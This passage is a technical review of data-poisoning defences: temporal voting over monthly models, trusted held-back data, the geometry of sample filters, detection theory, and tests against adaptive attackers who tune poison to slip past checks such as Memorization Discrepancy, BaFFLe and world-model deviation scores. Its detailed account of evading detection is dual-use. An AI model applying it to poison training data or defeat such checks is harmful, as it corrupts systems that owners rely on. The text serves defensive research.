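If the owner keeps several old checkpoints, one of them may date from before the attack. But when each checkpoint is trained starting from the one before, all those saved after the attack began may contain the poison. In a majority vote, the poisoned checkpoints could easily outnumber the clean ones.

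*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) avoids this by training a separate model on each month's data and having the most recent models vote on every input. The defense assumes that an attacker can send any amount of poisoned data but can't backdate it, so an attack that began eight months ago can affect only the last eight models.

Suppose 24 monthly models vote on a message. Of the 16 that predate the attack, 13 classify it as spam and three as legitimate. Even if the other eight all label it legitimate, spam still wins by 13 votes to 11. Without knowing which models are clean or whether an attack has happened, the owner can use the votes to work out how long ago an attack must have started to be able to change a given prediction.

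Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting nearly 192,000 headlines, published by the news site HuffPost between 2012 and 2017, into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. They report that with 24 models voting, a "sizable share" of the headlines was guaranteed to be classified correctly despite any attack that had begun within the last 8 to 11 months. The guarantee also covered attacks that began earlier, provided they lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. An attack that began earlier and lasted longer could still change the result of the vote.

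Adding more old models strengthened the guarantees but slightly reduced accuracy. The effect of older data varied widely between categories. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59% of the time, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel, training on 12 months instead of one raised accuracy from 52% to 62%. An owner might therefore want older references for some classes than for others.

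The method requires little extra training if the owner already trains a new model every month. In the experiment, all the models shared one pretrained feature extractor, and only the final layer was new each month. Voting therefore takes little computation, but any poison in the shared extractor would affect every vote.

### Held-back data and dated records

Held-back data that the attacker has never touched can help test a doubtful reference. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), a defence called DUTI, which uses a small trusted set, generally did well but performed poorly on Boston Housing, a dataset of house prices. Testing on held-back data, like any acceptance test, won't reveal a backdoor unless the data includes the trigger. The owner might detect delayed poisoning by training a copy of the model on a few held-back batches and watching for a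 collapse. However, Pang and colleagues prepared their model to collapse after training on one chosen batch, so other batches might have no effect.

An owner with no trusted data has to choose some from a stream that may already contain poison. Zeng and colleagues found that several automatic ways of doing this were worse than choosing at random. Their method searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part predicts the other badly, since poison tends to follow different patterns from clean data. They report that the examples it selected were completely clean under a wide range of attacks. But new clean data also follows different patterns, so in a deployed learner the method might leave out the newest examples, which the owner most needs for judging current data.

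Records of when and where each example arrived are useful once the owner has found some of the poison. If the earliest known poisoned message came from an account created in March, the owner can look for other messages from that account, roll back to a checkpoint from February, and retrain on the later data without the suspect account. If no better record exists, Wang and Feizi suggest using the date when the owner first saw an example, since an attacker outside the system can't change it. But the attacker may have sent poison earlier than any the owner has found, so a checkpoint from well before March is safer, though it leaves more data to retrain on.

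## Attackers who know the check

An attacker who knows the check can look through all the poison that would pass it and choose whatever does the most damage. How well the check protects the learner then depends on

H(t) = the largest harm(P) over all poison P with s(P; R) ≤ t,

where s is the score, R the reference and t the threshold. If H(t) is small, poison that passes is nearly harmless. If it is large, the check only changes which poison the attacker sends.

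A test on attackers who don't know about the check gives little information about H(t). Suppose a check catches every copy of an attack that would have cut accuracy by 30 points. Its detection rate in that test is 100%, whether another version of the attack that scores just below the threshold would cut accuracy by 25 points or by only 1.

### A filter as a region of permitted samples

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) works out when a filter can stop an attacker who knows the filter. The learner is a two-class logistic regression with a single weight vector θ. It takes one gradient step per sample and discards any sample outside a fixed permitted set. The attacker knows this set and all the honest data, and can insert up to K samples anywhere in the stream. The attacker wants the learner to end up with particular weights, θ*.

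For this kind of learner, a message x labelled "not spam" changes the weights exactly as the opposite message, −x, would if labelled "spam". One map can therefore show all permitted samples as points labelled "spam", with each "not spam" message x plotted at −x. Each point pulls the weights in the direction from the origin to that point.

In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis measures sales language and the vertical axis measures signs of an existing correspondence, both relative to the average message, so values can be negative. Average spam is at (2, −1) and average legitimate mail is at (−2, 1), which also becomes (2, −1) when both signs are flipped. The attacker wants the filter to ignore sales language, which means moving the weights straight to the left.

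The simplest filter limits the norm of each sample. The permitted region is then a disc around the origin, so the attacker can find a permitted point in any direction. Wang and colleagues prove that this filter is always weak. If the permitted samples are those with ‖x‖ ≤ R, the attacker can bring the weights within ε of θ* whenever

K > C log(λ/ε),

where λ is the norm of θ* and C doesn't depend on ε.

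The logarithm appears because each poisoned sample removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is a tenth, 22 samples reduce the distance to a tenth of its original value and 44 to a hundredth. A stricter limit slows the attack, since C is roughly proportional to 1/R when R is small, but it also rejects more honest data.

### When the target is out of reach

The second theorem covers other filters. In it, F′ is the permitted region on the map, θ₀ is the initial weights, and θ_c is the weights after training on the honest data alone.

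- If F′ contains a line segment, however short, that runs from the origin in the direction θ* − θ_c, then about C log(λ/ε) samples are again enough.
- If F′ lies inside a convex region G, and no point of G lies in the direction θ* − θ₀ from the origin, then no number of samples can produce θ*.

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The second part holds because every gradient step adds a positive multiple of some permitted point to the weights. Because G is convex, any sum of positive multiples of points in G has the same direction as some point in G. If G has no point in the target's direction, the attacker can't move the weights in that direction by combining points.

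The table applies this to the two-dimensional example. The second and third filters accept a message only if it lies within a set distance of its class average, which the owner calculates from clean data.

| Filter | Permitted region on the map | Permitted points straight to the left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at most 1 | disc around (0, 0) | up to 1 unit away | rapid poisoning |
| Within 2.5 of the class average | disc around (2, −1) | up to 0.29 units away | rapid, but slower |
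| Within 2 of the class average | disc around (2, −1) | none | target out of reach |

The change comes when the disc's radius falls below √5, or about 2.24, because the disc then no longer contains the origin.

In a third regime, between these two, the region contains points in the right direction but none close to the origin. Attacks can then be rapid, slow or impossible. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight that the attacker wants to move from 0.5 to 1. An attacker who can choose any sample up to size 10 needs only one. If every sample must have size 10, the attacker needs at least 8. If every sample must have size 20, the attacker needs at least 551, because the model already predicts such large samples almost perfectly and hardly learns from them. With samples of size 2.5, the first one moves the weight past the target to about 1.06, and further samples can only move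 it higher.

In that last case the attack counts as impossible, although the weight ends up 0.06 from the target. The theorem only rules out reaching one exact set of weights, which is much weaker than ruling out harm. In the map example, the strictest filter still accepts a message at (1, 0.7) labelled "spam". If the weights start at (1, −0.5), roughly 50 copies of this message with a step size of 0.1 would move them to (2, 0.2). That would raise the spam probability of a message at (0, 2), from someone the user often writes to, from 27% to 60%. The spam filter would then block legitimate mail, even though the attacker hasn't reached the original target.

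The theorems also depend on the simple learner. Wang and colleagues leave neural networks, backdoors and attacks on chosen inputs to future work. In a neural network, training also changes the features, so the map would change.

### The same geometry for a reference check

Wang and colleagues didn't analyse reference checks, but their second theorem applies to one if the reference is a fixed logistic regression. Take the rule from Collinge and colleagues, which rejects an example if the reference gives its label a probability below β. On the map, the permitted points z are those with

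w_ref · z ≥ ln(β / (1 − β)),

where w_ref is the reference's weight vector. This region is everything on one side of a straight line.

With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is −2.2, so the origin is inside the permitted region. The region therefore contains a short segment in every direction, and the attacker can approach any target quickly. The reference gives either label a probability of about 50% for samples near the origin, so these samples pass the check, but they still move the weights.

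When β is 0.5 or more, the line passes through the origin or beyond it, and many targets are unreachable. If the learner starts from the reference, these include the weights that would reverse all its decisions. But the check now also rejects every example that the reference misclassifies, so the learner can never use an honest correction. The theorem doesn't cover the rule from Collinge and colleagues as used in practice, because that rule relies on the learner's own previous weights, which change with each step.

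A filter doesn't always have to be so strict to work. Wang and colleagues tested three filters on four datasets against attackers who knew the filter and tried to reverse the classifier by adding 80 to 200 samples. The Slab filter, which measures a sample's distance from its class average only along the line joining the two class averages, worked best. It kept attackers from reaching their target even when it retained 70% to 80% of the honest examples. The norm limit was the weakest. Some attacks also failed where the theory predicted rapid poisoning, because C grows as the filter gets stricter and the attackers had a fixed number of samples.

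The owner built the filters from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter, and the datasets didn't drift. A deployed learner would have to update the class averages as its data changed, which gives the attacker another opportunity to interfere.

### Two theories of hidden poison

Two more recent papers discuss different tests, so their conclusions only seem to contradict each other. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) argues that effective poisoning always makes a dataset detectably different. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves that effective poison can leave almost no trace.

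Esfandiari and colleagues consider labelled data that an attacker has poisoned with a trigger. They argue that poison can work only if it depends statistically on the clean data, and that a test can detect this dependence. This guarantee holds no matter how much computing power the attacker has, and the test runs in reasonable time. They report error rates close to those of the best existing detectors.

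The guarantee is only that the verdict on a whole data source will be better than guessing, so a test that was right 51% of the time would satisfy it. The owner must also know that the source was once clean. The proof assumes that clean data is exchangeable, meaning that shuffling its order wouldn't change its statistical behaviour. Mail that changes between July and December isn't exchangeable, so an owner couldn't rely on the guarantee to tell ordinary drift from poison.

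Granziol studies kernel ridge regression, which he uses as an exact mathematical model of very wide neural networks. The poison is a tight cluster of mislabelled examples. One way to look for it is to measure how sharply the model's loss curves as the input changes, since a backdoor can add a spike in one direction. For a common type of kernel, the size of the spike is

(r² / ℓ⁴) × (Δf)².

Here Δf is how much the poison changes the model's output on an input with the trigger, r is the distance between that input and the poisoned cluster, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If Δf stays the same and r shrinks tenfold, the spike shrinks a hundredfold. When r is very small compared with ℓ, the backdoor works at nearly full strength, but the spike can't be distinguished from the normal curvature.

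Poison that passes this curvature test can still be harmful. But because Δf stays large, a clean earlier model and the poisoned one would still give different outputs on the triggered input. The owner could detect the poison by comparing those outputs, if they had such an input to test.

Granziol also proves that penalising the model for being too sensitive to its inputs weakens the poison, so an owner who can't detect the poison can still limit the damage. But he proves that the same penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely, and in his experiments on image classifiers, a stronger penalty always lowered test accuracy.

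### Poison that keeps Memorization Discrepancy low

Zhu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about Memorization Discrepancy, their comparison of an earlier model's output with the current one's. The attacker has the same earlier model as the owner and penalizes the discrepancy when designing the poison. The attack is delayed, meaning that several poisoned batches prepare the model to collapse on the final one. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where the model's accuracy started at 86.3%.

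| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy after preparation | Accuracy after the final batch | Drop in the final batch | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.0 points | 35.0 points |
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 59.9% | 21.0 points | 26.4 points |
| 0.1 | 80.9% | 69.8% | 11.1 points | 16.5 points |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 74.9% | 5.4 points | 11.4 points |

The final collapse shrinks from 30 points to about 5, which is good evidence that keeping the discrepancy low limits the damage this attack can do. But with the largest penalty, the model still loses 11.4 points in total, more than half of them before the final batch.

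Zhu and colleagues trained the model without their defence, so the experiment measures only the damage done by the constrained images. They didn't report how many of those images would have scored below the threshold, and a penalty pushes the score down without guaranteeing that it ends up low enough. The results therefore give a few measurements of harm without the matching scores, which is only part of what is needed to estimate H(t).

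The method's designers ran the test themselves, using one way of adding the penalty to an existing attack. An outside attacker with more time might find poison that does more damage at the same discrepancy. Any single attack gives only a lower bound on H(t), because H(t) is a maximum over all the poison that could pass.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the defence against three ways of calculating the pixel changes. Final accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 79.3%, so the defence doesn't depend on the attacker using one particular formula, but none of the three was designed to pass the check.

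### Attackers who run the check on their own data

Andreina and colleagues report that BaFFLe, their method of testing each federated update for unusual changes in per-class errors, caught nearly all the adaptive attacks against it. Their attacker controls one participant and knows the method and its settings, including the number of votes needed to reject an update. The attacker crafts an update that makes the model misclassify only the backdoor examples, and submits it only if it passes the check on the attacker's own data.

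The attacker doesn't have the other participants' data, so an update that looks normal on the attacker's images may still change the error rates on another participant's. The table shows the share of these attacks that each version of the check missed on CIFAR-10.

| Data held by participants / server | Participants vote | Server alone | Both vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 11% | 33% | 0% |
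| 95% / 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% / 1% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The miss rates are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been as few as nine attacks in each setting. In the 99% / 1% split, the participants missed 11% of ordinary attacks but none of the adaptive ones, a difference that may be due to chance.

The server's data was as secret as the participants', but the server alone missed a third of the attacks in two of the three settings. One secret dataset may happen to resemble the attacker's, but ten from different people are less likely to.

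In the worst cases, about half of the validators misjudged a poisoned update. Andreina and colleagues estimate from this that the vote can tolerate three dishonest validators out of ten. The test covered one backdoor and one way of adapting to the check. It didn't include attackers who had gathered data similar to the validators' or who spread the backdoor over many small updates.

### Harm from data that a trusted model finds normal

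The most worrying result concerns a different kind of learner, the world model, which predicts what will happen if a robot or other agent takes a certain action. The agent uses these predictions to plan. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Sun and Zheng study owners who train such a model on clean data and then update it with records of the agent's own experience. The attacker can alter up to 10% of the 5,000 records in an update, changing the recorded outcomes of actions.

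The altered outcomes stay about as close to the trusted model's predictions as unaltered ones. On one task, the average relative deviation was 0.051 for clean records and 0.052 when poisoned records were included. After the update, the agents' performance fell on all twelve simulated tasks, by 4% to 25%. Attacks designed with less emphasis on staying hidden did more damage.

A standard detector that adds up prediction errors over time did little better than guessing on the well-hidden poison in two tasks, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. Less carefully hidden poison was easier to find, with an AUC of 0.86. Another defence, which discards the records that deviate most from the trusted model, made the damage worse on the task where Hu and colleagues tested it. They suspect it threw away clean records and kept the poison.

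But the detectors weren't adapted to this attack either. Hu and colleagues used standard ones, and they say that stronger detectors might succeed. The attacker also had considerable advantages in the main tests, including the model's exact weights and the ability to rewrite its training records.

The updated model's prediction error was higher than the trusted model's on all twelve tasks, by about 9% on one and more than threefold on another. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. An owner who compared the two models on trusted records before release might therefore notice a problem that checks of the incoming data missed. Some of the increase may come from ordinary fine-tuning, though, because the comparison is with the model before the update, not one updated on clean data.

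Staying close to the reference weakened this attack much less than it weakened the one in Zhu's experiment, because the two checks measure different things and the attackers have different powers. Zhu's attacker can change only the pixels of an image and must leave its label correct, while this one changes the outcome the model learns to predict, which is closer to changing a label. An agent that plans several steps ahead also builds each prediction on the last, so small errors can add up to a bad decision. Low scores can accompany small harm on one learner and substantial harm on another, and an owner can't assume which applies without testing.

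### What would make evasion costly

Keeping the reference secret would make the attacker guess the score. An employee or a published paper may reveal the design of the check, but the owner can leave the design public and hide only the reference data or the choice of checkpoint, changing them regularly like a password.

The BaFFLe experiment directly tested secret reference data. The earlier models were not secret, because the server sends them to the validators, and some validators may work for the attacker. Zhu and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker the owner's reference, so they didn't test how much secrecy would add to Memorization Discrepancy. A substitute model might serve the attacker almost as well. Hu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of poison designed on a different model from the victim's, and they think the result suggests that attackers may not need the exact weights.

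With several references, the attacker must satisfy all of them. In the geometry from Wang and colleagues, the permitted region becomes the overlap of the separate regions. If every region contains a short segment from the origin toward the target, so does their overlap, and the attacker still succeeds quickly. Adding more such references doesn't prevent this, but a single reference that puts the target out of reach does. For more complex learners, nobody knows in advance which reference that is, which is a reason to use varied ones.

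More references also mean more false alarms if any one of them can reject data. Five references that each independently reject 5% of clean data would together reject 23%. Rejecting data only by majority vote avoids most of these false alarms, but it lets through poison that passes the check against most of the references.

The owner could instead choose one reference at random for each update. Suppose there are three references, and the attacker's poison passes the check against two of them. The poison would pass any single check two times in three, but would pass ten in a row less than 2% of the time. This would help most against slow attacks, which need many updates. BaFFLe tested several secret datasets and evaluated each update against a history of recent models. But neither Andreina and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker against a random choice of checkpoints.

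Limiting the attacker's share of the data doesn't depend on secrecy, and it has been tested most against attackers who know the defence. Its value depends on how hard the task is. Wang and colleagues prove this with two examples in which the attacker adds one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones and the only filter is a norm limit of 1. In the first, the input is a single number whose sign gives the label, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean samples. In the second, each clean sample carries information about only one of 10,000 features, and the attacker can, with a probability above 99%, make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million clean samples.

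In the second task, a clean sample corrects one weight, while a poisoned one can push all 10,000 slightly in the wrong direction. Experiments with 10% of the stream poisoned followed the same pattern. Errors were lowest on a medical dataset with nine features and highest on film reviews, where the attack could cause more than one error per poisoned sample. The learner usually did best when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean samples, because a stricter filter slowed learning and a looser one let the attacker move faster.

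Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the attacker's share in another way, by adding honest records to the update while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. This weakened the attack but didn't stop it.
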